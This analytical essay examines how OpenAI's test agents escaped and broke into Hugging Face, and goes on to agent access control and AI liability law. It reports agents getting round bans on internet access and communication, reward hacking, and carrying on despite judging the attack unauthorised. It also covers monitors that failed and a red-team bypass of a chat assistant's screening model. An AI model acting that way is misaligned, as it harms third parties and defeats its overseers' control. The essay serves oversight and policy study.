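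Hugging Face's experience supports this. It used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. It first tried Anthropic's models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work, so it switched to a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. People familiar with OpenAI's testing told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once, which produce too much data for employees to follow in real time.

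OpenAI also had an automated monitor that could have helped. It checks a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem, for signs of misconduct. OpenAI used it on many training runs but not on this evaluation. When the company later ran the current version on the records, it found that this version would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

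That test somewhat overstated the monitor's ability at the time of the incident, because OpenAI had since used lessons from the incident to make it better at catching this kind of behaviour. A page also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June people had already overruled an alarm from an automated tool.

The case for automation is strongest for July 11 to 13, when hundreds of agents were attacking at once, and much weaker for the weeks before. Anscombe notes that the talk dispelled the idea that everything had happened too fast for anyone to intervene. The agents first reached the internet 46 days before they entered Hugging Face, and the June alert came 14 days before they entered, so people had time to meet and discuss a response.

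In his July essay *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Schneier called the breach a "major security failure" that OpenAI had turned into publicity. He still wants policy to concentrate on defence, because anyone can now run a capable open model without safeguards, and rules about American companies' models won't prevent that. This is a good reason for Hugging Face to automate its defences, but it does little to excuse OpenAI, which was running the agents itself and could have ended the test.

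### Did people fail to set limits?

Anscombe calls the breach "a human failing". In this view, the people in charge had not fully established what the agents were allowed to do, and they let agents with unrelated tasks cooperate. The best evidence for this view is the June 27 decision, which Anscombe's account of the talk does not mention.

The lack of monitoring is more evidence. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully watched agents on its coding platform but ran evaluations on a separate system that it did not monitor by default (*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026). Forlini reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, could not see why leading AI companies don't analyse their agents' logs, a practice he called "101 of agent monitoring".

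OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards because it wanted to measure the most that the models could do, and a model that refuses to hack gets a low score. This only justifies switching off the refusals, because a monitor that reads the records and alerts a person doesn't have to lower the score.

Anscombe is less convincing on setting limits. OpenAI had set several. In many of these tasks the agents had neither internet access nor permission to communicate, and they got around both restrictions. Schneier assumed in July that the model had not understood the difference between solving the benchmark and stealing the answers. Records OpenAI published in August show that some agents had at least noticed the difference. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another hesitated until a third agent posted "GO", which it took as authorisation.

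Some agents refused to take part after reading the message board, so a clearer instruction might have persuaded more of them. That alone would not have been enough, because a few hundred willing agents could do the damage without the rest. The limits needed enforcement that the agents could not argue or hack their way past. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit safety systems for nuclear plants, told Booth that the test environment was never truly sealed, because OpenAI had left it connected to another service. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect their safety systems from the internet.

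The phrase "a human failing" also leaves open whose failing it was. Whoever forgot the file made a trivial mistake, and any large collection of tasks will contain a few broken ones. The on-call staff made a much more serious misjudgement, but they may have had no clear rule for when to stop a run. The managers seem more responsible, because they let evaluations run unmonitored and had no reliable way to pass warnings between teams. They could have prevented the breach without having to guess correctly on a Saturday whether to stop a run.

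### "Unintended side effect"

The speakers at Black Hat called the agents' turn to hacking an "unintended side effect" of an impossible task, which makes the breach sound like bad luck. Forrester reported that the phrase "landed badly" and objected that the agents' incentives, tools and environment had produced these effects, which the designers had not modelled.

OpenAI's report largely supports Forrester's view. In one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, agents increasingly probed the systems around them, and some received rewards after doing so. One agent, assigned to recreate a piece of software, exploited a flaw to access the original, copied it and earned a high reward. Earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking, and a model that succeeds at it in training becomes more likely to try it again.

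The choice of tasks made things worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. OpenAI had trained the model to be highly persistent, given it a very large reasoning budget and set it problems that may have no honest solution. The agents rarely gave up. Nobody at OpenAI wanted them to attack another company, but people there had chosen each of the conditions that made an attack likely.

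If anything, "had not modelled" is too generous, because researchers have known about reward hacking for at least a decade. In April, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access during internal use. The company found out when a researcher received an email from the model. The employee who spoke to Booth said that related incidents had been happening inside OpenAI "for a while", which may refer to the first note on May 12. By the restart in July, people at OpenAI had already seen the agents do most of these things.

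Forrester's objection therefore best explains why the agents behaved as they did, but it doesn't identify who should have intervened. Anscombe's reading is better at identifying who, once "human" includes the managers as well as the person who wrote the task. OpenAI has since moved towards both views. In its report, it treats the breach as a failure of alignment (the effort to make models behave as their developers intend) as much as a failure of security. OpenAI's September page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, acknowledges that the company had first understood the breach primarily as a security issue.

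### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI deactivated the research model behind most of the attack and restricted access to it. It also paused reinforcement learning on the newest models it intended to release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and Axios reported that the company was delaying its next model, Astra. These expensive steps make it harder to dismiss the talk as publicity.

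Other changes address particular failures. OpenAI is building more isolated test environments. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach. A test like July's would now be monitored. OpenAI is also changing its rewards so that a model can do well by pointing out that a task is broken or by stopping safely.

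OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts is the change most relevant to June 27. Once the system pages responders, they have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false positive. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI's wording requires a person to do this, although CyberScoop describes the pause as automatic. The company is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

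In June, the responders found that the alert was real but let the run continue. The new rule would have required them to pause it, but only if the system had classed the alert as severe. It might not have, because a monitor on a hacking test has to distinguish the hacking that OpenAI asked for from the hacking it didn't. If the monitor is too sensitive, staff will keep pausing harmless tests and may learn to distrust it. OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down the most serious cases automatically. That would take the decision away from the person on call, but the software would still have to distinguish between the two kinds of hacking.

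## AI agents with the access of an employee

OpenAI's agents broke into systems that nobody had meant them to reach, but most companies have the more ordinary problem of agents that were given access on purpose. Several speakers at Black Hat, including David Weston, said that AI agents log in, use tools and inherit permissions as employees do, but without the oversight, policy and governance that would make them accountable. This was Tony Anscombe's main takeaway from the conference in his general report for WeLiveSecurity.

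Companies can't hold an AI agent accountable in all the ways they hold an employee accountable. If a hospital's purchasing clerk pays the wrong supplier, the hospital can question the clerk and, if necessary, dismiss them. Switching off an agent punishes nobody, and the agent's account of its own actions may be wrong. The hospital therefore has to trace the agent's actions to a person, such as whoever gave the instruction or set the limits. To do that, the agent needs what the clerk already has: its own login, defined authority, suitable permissions, an activity record and a manager.

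### What goes wrong without each of these

Many agents have no login of their own. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) surveyed 228 IT and security professionals for the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit. Of these, 43% said their agents used shared accounts, 31% said agents worked under an employee's identity, and 36% said agents had a dedicated identity (respondents could choose several answers). If an agent uses a shared account, an organization can't tell who or what acted. It also can't lock out a misbehaving agent without locking out everything else that uses the account.

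Delegated authority is what a person has asked an agent to do, which is usually less than the agent can do. In August, an AI assistant in Australia altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, the user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not undo it. Without a record of what the user asked for, it is hard to tell afterwards whether the agent or the user went too far.

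An agent that takes instructions from several people may also do things for them that they aren't allowed to do themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives the example of an agent that installs patches. An employee from outside the IT team asks it to install one and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the employee's do not. Security people call such an agent a confused deputy. It should have checked what the employee was allowed to request.

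Permissions are the limits that the hospital's systems enforce regardless of what anyone tells the agent. If they are too broad, the hospital depends on the agent never making a mistake or being tricked. In Baron's survey, 74% agreed that agents often get more access than they need, though most of these agreed only "somewhat". In *Back to the Future*, Fisher and Galluzzo of NIST, the US standards agency, warn that agents try many routes to a goal and may delete entire datasets if their access allows it.

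The hospital also needs a record of each action, including which tool the agent used and on whose behalf. Without one, it may discover that money is missing but not how it was lost. The deleted firewall logs show why an agent should not be able to change its own records. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to link each action to a human authorisation.

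Finally, somebody has to decide what the agent is for, review its permissions and retire it. In Baron's survey, the security team was mainly responsible for agents' access at 28% of organisations, developers at 21% and IT at 19%, while 9% had no clear owner. When respondents were asked who was responsible after an agent did something unintended, 28% named security or IT, 25% named developers, 18% named the business or product owner and 15% were unsure, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026).

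A technical team can manage an agent's account, but it may not know what a proper payment looks like. The head of purchasing does, so they are probably a better owner for an AI agent that handles purchasing.

### A purchasing agent pays a false invoice

Suppose the hospital's AI purchasing agent reads invoices that arrive by email, compares them with orders and pays them. A criminal sends an invoice for $18,400 that seems to come from the company that services the hospital's scanners, with a note saying the company has changed banks. The agent updates the bank details and pays. Three weeks later, the real company asks for payment.

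What the hospital can find out depends on the account the agent used:

| Account | What the payment record shows | Who can be held to account |
|---|---|---|
| Shared finance account | The finance account changed the bank details and paid. Four employees and two other programs use the same account. | Nobody, for the payment itself. The manager who allowed the shared account can answer for the poor evidence. |
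| A clerk's account | The clerk changed the bank details and paid. | The clerk, apparently, even if the clerk never saw the invoice. |
| The agent's own identity, linked to an owner | The purchasing agent changed the bank details after reading a particular email, then paid. | The head of purchasing, as owner, must explain the payment. Whoever let the agent change bank details unchecked could have prevented it. |

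The clerk's account may be the worst of the three, because the record is misleading, not just incomplete. The hospital could discipline an innocent clerk, or a dishonest clerk could send money to a friend and blame the agent. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that agents working in a user's account undermine non-repudiation, the assurance that people can't plausibly deny what they did. Non-repudiation is especially important for financial transactions.

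This kind of confusion is common, but perhaps less so than the headlines suggest. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) is the press release for Baron's survey. Its headline refers to the 68% of organisations that could not tell agents' actions from people's "very clearly", but some of them may have been able to do so fairly well. The survey also found that 69% agreed they could trace an agent's action to whoever or whatever started it, although only 25% agreed strongly. Aembit, which sells software for managing agents' access, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

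Giving the agent its own identity would not have stopped the payment and might not even reveal an attack. In another example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses it to approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the agent is allowed to approve payments. To discover the attack, the hospital would also need to know what prompted each approval.

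A person could approve every payment, but Fisher and Galluzzo warn that people who see too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. If the agent handled 200 invoices a day and three had new bank details, a clerk could phone those three suppliers and let the agent pay the rest. theCUBE Research's *What Black Hat 2026 Revealed About the Future of Security Operations* (2026) similarly recommends reserving human judgement for ambiguous or consequential decisions, because approving everything only moves the bottleneck.

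### The grocery chain's chat assistant

One talk at Black Hat described a real agent with access it did not need. According to Calpouzos, researchers from Rein Security got a grocery chain's chat assistant to run code of their choosing on the chain's server. The assistant was meant to help customers find products. The chain had added a second AI model to screen requests by their apparent intent, but the researchers bypassed it.

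SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* appears to describe the same case, but it doesn't name the retailer, so the retailer's customers can't ask it for an explanation. Rein Security found the problem on March 12, reported it the next day, and said the retailer still hadn't fixed it on July 16. The researchers said they hadn't changed production systems or seen other users' data, but a criminal might have done either.

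Calpouzos doubts that an assistant for finding products needs to run arbitrary code. If it couldn't, the researchers might still have persuaded it to give silly answers, but they could not have used it this way to run commands on the server. If the retailer needed code to compare prices, for example, its developers could have written a fixed function or confined the code to a sandbox with no access to the rest of the server.

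The screening model was a weaker protection because it had to recognise every harmful request, however a customer phrased it. Calpouzos left the conference believing that no amount of prompting or filtering can make an agent fully safe from manipulation. For agents that need access to sensitive systems, Calpouzos recommends a deterministic control, which applies a fixed rule every time. The hospital could use one that blocks payments to any bank account a clerk has not confirmed, even if the agent classifies the invoice as genuine.

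### Forrester's proposal to monitor intent

Jeff Pollard and Heidi Shey of Forrester argued in their Black Hat briefing that companies should also monitor what agents are trying to do. An agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. The purchasing agent, for example, might settle a dispute about a scanner by looking up which patients used it, summarising their appointments and emailing the summary to the supplier. It may have permission to read the records, write summaries and send emails, but the hospital would not want it to combine those permissions in this way.

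"Intent" sounds like a claim about an agent's mind, but Forrester's *Intent Is The New Epicenter Of Agentic Security* defines it as the relationship between an assigned objective, its constraints and the path the agent takes over time. The user's prompt is only part of this. Forrester distinguishes five layers, which for the purchasing agent might be:

- **Maker:** The developer designed the agent to process invoices.
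- **Organisation:** The hospital deployed it to pay genuine suppliers on time.
- **Role:** Purchasing clerks may ask it to settle invoices for existing orders.
- **User:** One clerk wants to clear the backlog before the weekend.
- **Agent:** The agent decides to accept new bank details from an email so that it can finish.

Here the agent did what the clerk wanted but did not serve the hospital's purpose. To notice this, the hospital would need records of who delegated the task, the agent's goals and reasoning, the tools it used, the data it moved, what it changed and how the task ended. Forrester's *The AEGIS Framework* reports that most large companies lack records of this kind, such as prompt sequences and the model's reasoning.

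Pollard and Shey sort an agent's behaviour into four categories. Paying a genuine invoice would presumably be "engineered helpfulness", because the developer designed the agent to do that. Noticing without being asked that a supplier had billed the hospital twice would be "emergent helpfulness". Paying the criminal by mistake would be "accidental harm", and "purposeful harm" might cover an agent that knowingly broke the rules. A security team can use the category to choose between a full investigation and an ordinary request to correct the agent's behaviour. The briefing included a 90-day plan for starting to apply the categories.

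### Can anyone read intent from a log?

The main objection is that the same actions can have several explanations. A log may record that the agent changed the bank details and made the payment, but a careless check, hidden instructions in the email or a stolen credential could each have led to this. The agent's written reasoning may help, but it is not proof. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their intentions, and that agents may behave differently during evaluations.

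Forrester's analysts partly agree. In their account of the conference, they wrote that understanding intent is harder than detecting harmful behaviour, which is harder than logging actions. They doubted that most companies could reconstruct events as OpenAI did, even with the right records, because those companies have much less computing power. They also warned that, without more precision, "securing intent" would become ordinary monitoring under a new name.

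Two analysts could read the same log of the OpenAI breach and put it in different categories. Forrester concludes that the agents intended to satisfy their objectives, not to hack a company, which sounds like accidental harm. But one agent carried on despite doubting that the attack was authorised, which sounds more purposeful.

The objection applies less to Forrester's definition than to the word "intent". A security team can see that emailing patients' appointments to a supplier went beyond the agent's task without knowing why the agent did it. The agents' reasoning can also be useful evidence, since OpenAI's improved monitor would have raised an alarm before its agents reached Hugging Face. But this depends on the hospital having defined the task and its limits precisely, and its systems could enforce many of those limits directly. If a clerk must confirm new bank details, the payment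 system can block an unconfirmed transfer without anyone judging the agent's intent.

### The case for giving agents less access

The older approach is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* argues that limiting what an agent can do reduces the need to judge its intent, because "there is less to judge in the first place". The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would probably exclude paying invoices.

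Least privilege would have prevented the $18,400 payment if it had limited the agent to paying bank accounts already on file. It would not stop every fraud, because a dishonest supplier could still use its real account to bill for a repair it never made. Tight restrictions can also stop an agent from finishing its task. In *When Software Becomes a User*, Wang describes teams that either restrict an agent this much or give it a powerful long-lived account "and hope". Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can set least privilege for an agent whose actions are hard to predict.

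One partial solution is to grant access for one task at a time. The purchasing agent could get permission to pay for one order, up to the agreed price, and lose it an hour later. Fisher and Galluzzo write that the tools for such narrow, short-lived permissions already exist. They also warn that an agent with strict limits may look for flaws or forgotten credentials that give it more access, as OpenAI's agents did. The hospital would still need to monitor the agent for such attempts.

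On balance, limiting access should come first. A limit works even when nobody is reading the logs, and the hospital can find out who set it. Monitoring intent is more useful for tasks that require broad access, where fixed rules can't anticipate every harmful combination of steps.

Standards for doing this are still at an early stage. NIST's concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since published a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and is still collecting feedback (NCCoE, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*).

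### Do companies know which agents they run?

A hospital can't limit or monitor an agent it doesn't know about. The best-known figure on this comes from another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), in which 82% of 418 respondents had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. Companies may have registered or removed the agents they found, so the result doesn't support the press release's claim that 82% of companies "have" unknown agents. Companies that look carefully should also find more agents, so the figure needn't contradict the 68% who reported good visibility, although the press release presents it that way. Token Security, which sells security for AI agents, paid for this survey and helped write the questions.

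Other surveys are less alarming, but not reassuring. According to an undated article by the Cloud Security Alliance, 21% of organisations keep a real-time list of their agents and 32% keep another kind of record, so about half have some inventory. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), commissioned by the software company AvePoint, found that 21.1% could not account for unsanctioned agent activity. Okta, which sells identity software, found in its *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) that fewer than half of security chiefs were confident that they could identify all their agents.

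The most independent evidence comes from a poll of more than 3,400 people by ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security staff. ISACA asked about AI systems in general, not whether companies had a list of their agents. According to ISACA (2026), 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 20% did not know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm. The largest group, 28%, said the board or executives would be responsible. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) also reports that 39% did not know whether a documented shutdown process existed.

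These answers don't prove that most companies can't stop their AI systems, because an auditor may not know about a procedure that the IT department practises every month. But in an emergency, the person who notices a problem has to know whom to call, as OpenAI's missed warnings showed.

Forgotten agents are a particular risk because they keep their access. Only 21% of organisations in the Token Security survey had a formal process for retiring agents. Token Security found that 65% of agentic chatbots had never been used but still held live credentials, a finding its chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, discusses in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026). Even if the true share is much lower, these permissions are the easiest to remove because nobody uses the agents that hold them.

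## Regulation and liability: who must explain and who must pay

A hospital can limit its own agents but not those of other companies, just as Hugging Face could not limit OpenAI's. Sean Cairncross, then the US National Cyber Director, told Black Hat on August 4 that governments should not fill this gap with regulation, but Tony Anscombe disagreed.

### Cairncross's case and the reply

Cairncross said that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth, development, and innovation" and be "obsolete 48 hours after" officials finished it, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026). He preferred "a flexible, adaptable structure" through which companies and the government would share information and respond to each incident.

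Technical rules can become outdated quickly, although forty-eight hours is an exaggeration. Models improved so much on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks between April and December that a standard written in April for the strength of test environments would probably be too weak now. Rules can also fail to cover a problem at all. The EU finished its AI Act in 2024, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers agents that escape during testing.

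Anscombe's one-sentence reply in WeLiveSecurity is that the boundaries on using AI remain blurred without some form of regulation. Frank Cilluffo and Nick Sellers of Auburn University's McCrary Institute make a fuller case in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here’s the mission* (2026). They propose requiring developers to report serious incidents quickly to the government and the affected organisations, and to preserve the evidence. They also want independent evaluators inside the leading labs, and authorities with the power to suspend work when a model's safeguards are inadequate for its abilities.

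OpenAI's conduct in July shows why the reporting and evidence rules could matter. Its staff erased the agents' message board, and Hugging Face had to disclose the attack without knowing its source. OpenAI can also drop its new rule for severe alerts at any time.

Cairncross's objection is strong against rules that prescribe particular safeguards. It is much weaker against a duty to tell the victim of a break-in, because a reporting deadline does not become obsolete when models improve. His own government's patching directive for federal agencies, BOD 26-04, is a binding rule of this kind. The power to suspend work is harder to defend, because somebody has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and few people outside the labs can do that. In July, when the EU was about to gain its enforcement powers, its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday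 with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

### From Black Hat to Cairncross's departure

Cairncross held his position through the autumn and gave further reasons for it. In September, he said that the US and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure", and that a country that fell behind would struggle to catch up, Starks reported. On October 1, he argued that a government that gets directly involved tends to start adjusting "the dials" itself, and that this is difficult to reverse (Starks (2026), in *National cyber director*).

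This strengthens his argument, since an outdated rule would do more harm if it were also hard to remove. But lawmakers can give a rule an expiry date, as Congress did with the 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats.

Cairncross also said that engineering work on "systems awareness" had increased by an order of magnitude since the Hugging Face breach, but he gave no figures. *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reports that he advised chief executives to find out which agents run on their systems and what those agents may access. A regulator might require something similar, but this advice is voluntary.

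Sean Cairncross left his post as national cyber director in November. Otto (2026), in *Sean Cairncross out as national cyber director*, cites reports that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, would take over in an acting role. President Trump had also rejected new regulation, so the administration's approach did not depend on Cairncross alone.

The administration has relied on agreements with the labs instead of rules. *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the White House followed the voluntary testing scheme in Executive Order 14409 with a second agreement on testing, which it did not publish. A company in Hugging Face's position therefore can't tell what the labs have promised or whether they have kept to it, even if the terms are strict. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*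 (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers were already calling the strategy "ad-hoc" during the week of Black Hat.

By late November, California had proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in labs, and a revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set minimum national standards (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). The president could veto any federal bill. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees a chance for Congress to pass light rules that address the main concerns.

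Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed lawsuits as an alternative to regulation. He told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety was to make AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate", and said the labs were asking for an exemption. Former President Barack Obama objected that the US does not treat airlines, drug companies or food companies this way. People can sue those companies, but the US also sets safety rules for them, partly because a lawsuit comes after the harm. Bessent's alternative also works only if people harmed by AI agents can win in court.

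### One break-in and three companies

Suppose firm A runs an agent built on laboratory B's model to look for flaws in A's software. The agent gets out of A's network and breaks into firm C, which stores scanned letters for hospitals in California and Ireland. It uses a previously unknown flaw in C's archive software, then an administrator's password that C had left in a readable file, and copies thousands of patients' letters. C spends $2 million investigating the intrusion and rebuilding its servers. Nobody at A or B told the agent to attack C.

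Several laws could require somebody to report this:

| Law | Who reports | To whom, and how fast |
|---|---|---|
| US federal health-privacy rules (HIPAA) | C, then the Californian hospital | C tells the hospital, which tells the patients and the US health department. Each has at most 60 days. |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | C, then the Irish hospital | C tells the hospital without undue delay. The hospital normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator. |
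| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | B, for a "critical safety incident" | The state's emergency office, within 15 days |
| EU AI Act | B, for a "serious incident" | The EU's AI Office, without undue delay |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The maker of the archive software | A national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours |

Firm A is not in the table, although it ran the agent and may be the first to know about the break-in. It could still have to report the break-in if it were a listed company or worked in a sector with its own reporting rules. If neither applies, C may have to work out for itself who broke in.

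Laboratory B may not have to report either. Under California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly and includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, which might cover the copied letters. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But B can report the incident only if it knows about it, and A may not have told it.

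The archive's maker has had to report exploited flaws since September 11, 2026, when that part of the Cyber Resilience Act took effect. After the 24-hour warning, it must send a fuller notice within 72 hours of learning of the exploitation and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The duty applies to flaws that a "malicious actor" has exploited, so the maker could argue that an agent nobody told to attack does not qualify. That would be a poor reason not to report the flaw, because a criminal could exploit it too. Under the Act's timetable, fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover do not apply until December 11, 2027, when most of its other duties also begin.

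### Whom could a regulator fine?

C and the hospitals may be the easiest to fine, even though they are the victims. Data-protection regulators on both sides of the Atlantic can penalise organisations for storing patients' records carelessly, and C left a password in a readable file.

The EU could also fine B under the AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since August 2, 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. All developers must document their models, with some exceptions for open ones. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

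Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach these duties up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If B had a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, and C would receive none of it.

Regulators would find it harder to hold A accountable. Most of the AI Act's duties for companies that use AI concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and an agent that checks A's own software probably is not one. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair business practices, but a first case usually ends in an order to change them rather than a fine. The FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October, according to Axios reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

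### Whom could C sue in the US?

The most obvious law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. It lets victims sue if, for example, they lost at least $5,000 within a year, and C lost far more. But the law applies to intentional access, and nobody at A intended the agent to enter C's servers. It also rules out claims for negligent software design, so C could not use it to sue B for training the model carelessly.

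The answer might change if A knew what was happening. Suppose an engineer at A gets an alert on Friday that the agent is on C's servers and lets it run until Monday. C could argue that from Friday onwards A was intentionally accessing its computers.

California's hacking law is somewhat broader, because it also covers anyone who knowingly causes a computer to be accessed without permission. A second California law, in force since January 2026, prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This helps C, but C still has to show that A or B acted knowingly, and both can still argue that they could not have foreseen the break-in or that someone else was at fault.

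Negligence does not require knowledge, but C would have to show that A or B owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and thereby caused C's loss. Foreseeability has become easier to prove. On the day Cairncross spoke, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed incidents with their own models. A company that now gives an agent hacking tools and leaves it unmonitored can't plausibly claim that harm was unforeseeable.

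The larger obstacle is that American courts often reject negligence claims between strangers when the loss is purely financial, and C spent its $2 million on investigators and new servers. C would have a better chance if the agent had destroyed data and the court treated that as property damage.

Suppose C overcomes this, and a California jury assigns 60% of the fault to A, 25% to B and 15% to C for the exposed password. C's award falls from $2 million to $1.7 million. For financial losses, California lets C collect the full $1.7 million from either A or B, which then have to settle how to divide it.

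Their contract can change that division. If C collects the full $1.7 million from A, A would normally seek B's $500,000 share from B. But if the contract caps B's liability at the $100,000 in fees that A paid last year, A recovers only that amount and bears the remaining $1.6 million. If A also promised to cover outsiders' claims against B, A could have to pay the full $1.7 million.

C never signed the contract, so it can still sue B. If A is a small company that goes bankrupt, B would have to pay C and would probably get little back from A, whatever A had promised.

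### What C could claim in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively hard to prove.

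C can't claim under the directive, because only individuals can. An Irish patient could claim for a medically recognised psychological injury after the letters leaked, but not for the loss of privacy alone. The archive's maker might be easier to claim against than B, because poor cybersecurity can make a product defective, and a maker remains liable even if someone else exploited the flaw. The patient could also seek compensation under the GDPR, which covers distress.

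In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in claims about AI. C would therefore have to sue under national law, and a negligence claim in Ireland would raise much the same problems as one in California.

### The Commission and the research exemption

In the example, B's model was already on sale. But OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, and most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI had not released. The Commission may now have to decide whether the AI Act covers such a case.

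*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic over a model that had got into three outside organisations. The companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission's first requests covered security, among other topics, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

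On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market, and said this had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

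Scannell's argument seems stronger. Under the Act, putting a system into service means supplying it for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to enter Hugging Face. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and an escape does not fit that definition well either.

The Commission has a better argument based on the duties themselves. A developer with a powerful model on the market has to assess and reduce serious risks from the "development" of such models, as well as from their sale and use. If OpenAI's risk assessments ignored the danger of escape, the Commission could treat that omission as the violation and use the breach as evidence. Stanciuc's article mentions a similar theory, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. OpenAI could reply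 that this reading would nearly eliminate the exemption for any company that already sells a powerful model.

The timing is also a problem, because the agents broke into Hugging Face in July, about three weeks before the Commission could impose fines. OpenAI could argue that a penalty for July would be retroactive, so the Commission would have a stronger case if it could show a failure that continued after August 2. A ruling could settle what duties developers have to the public during testing, but not whether OpenAI owes Hugging Face money.

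### The breach in Australia

Australia is the clearest example of the gap in reporting duties. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by Information Age in November 2026, reports that the government was planning tougher rules for AI.

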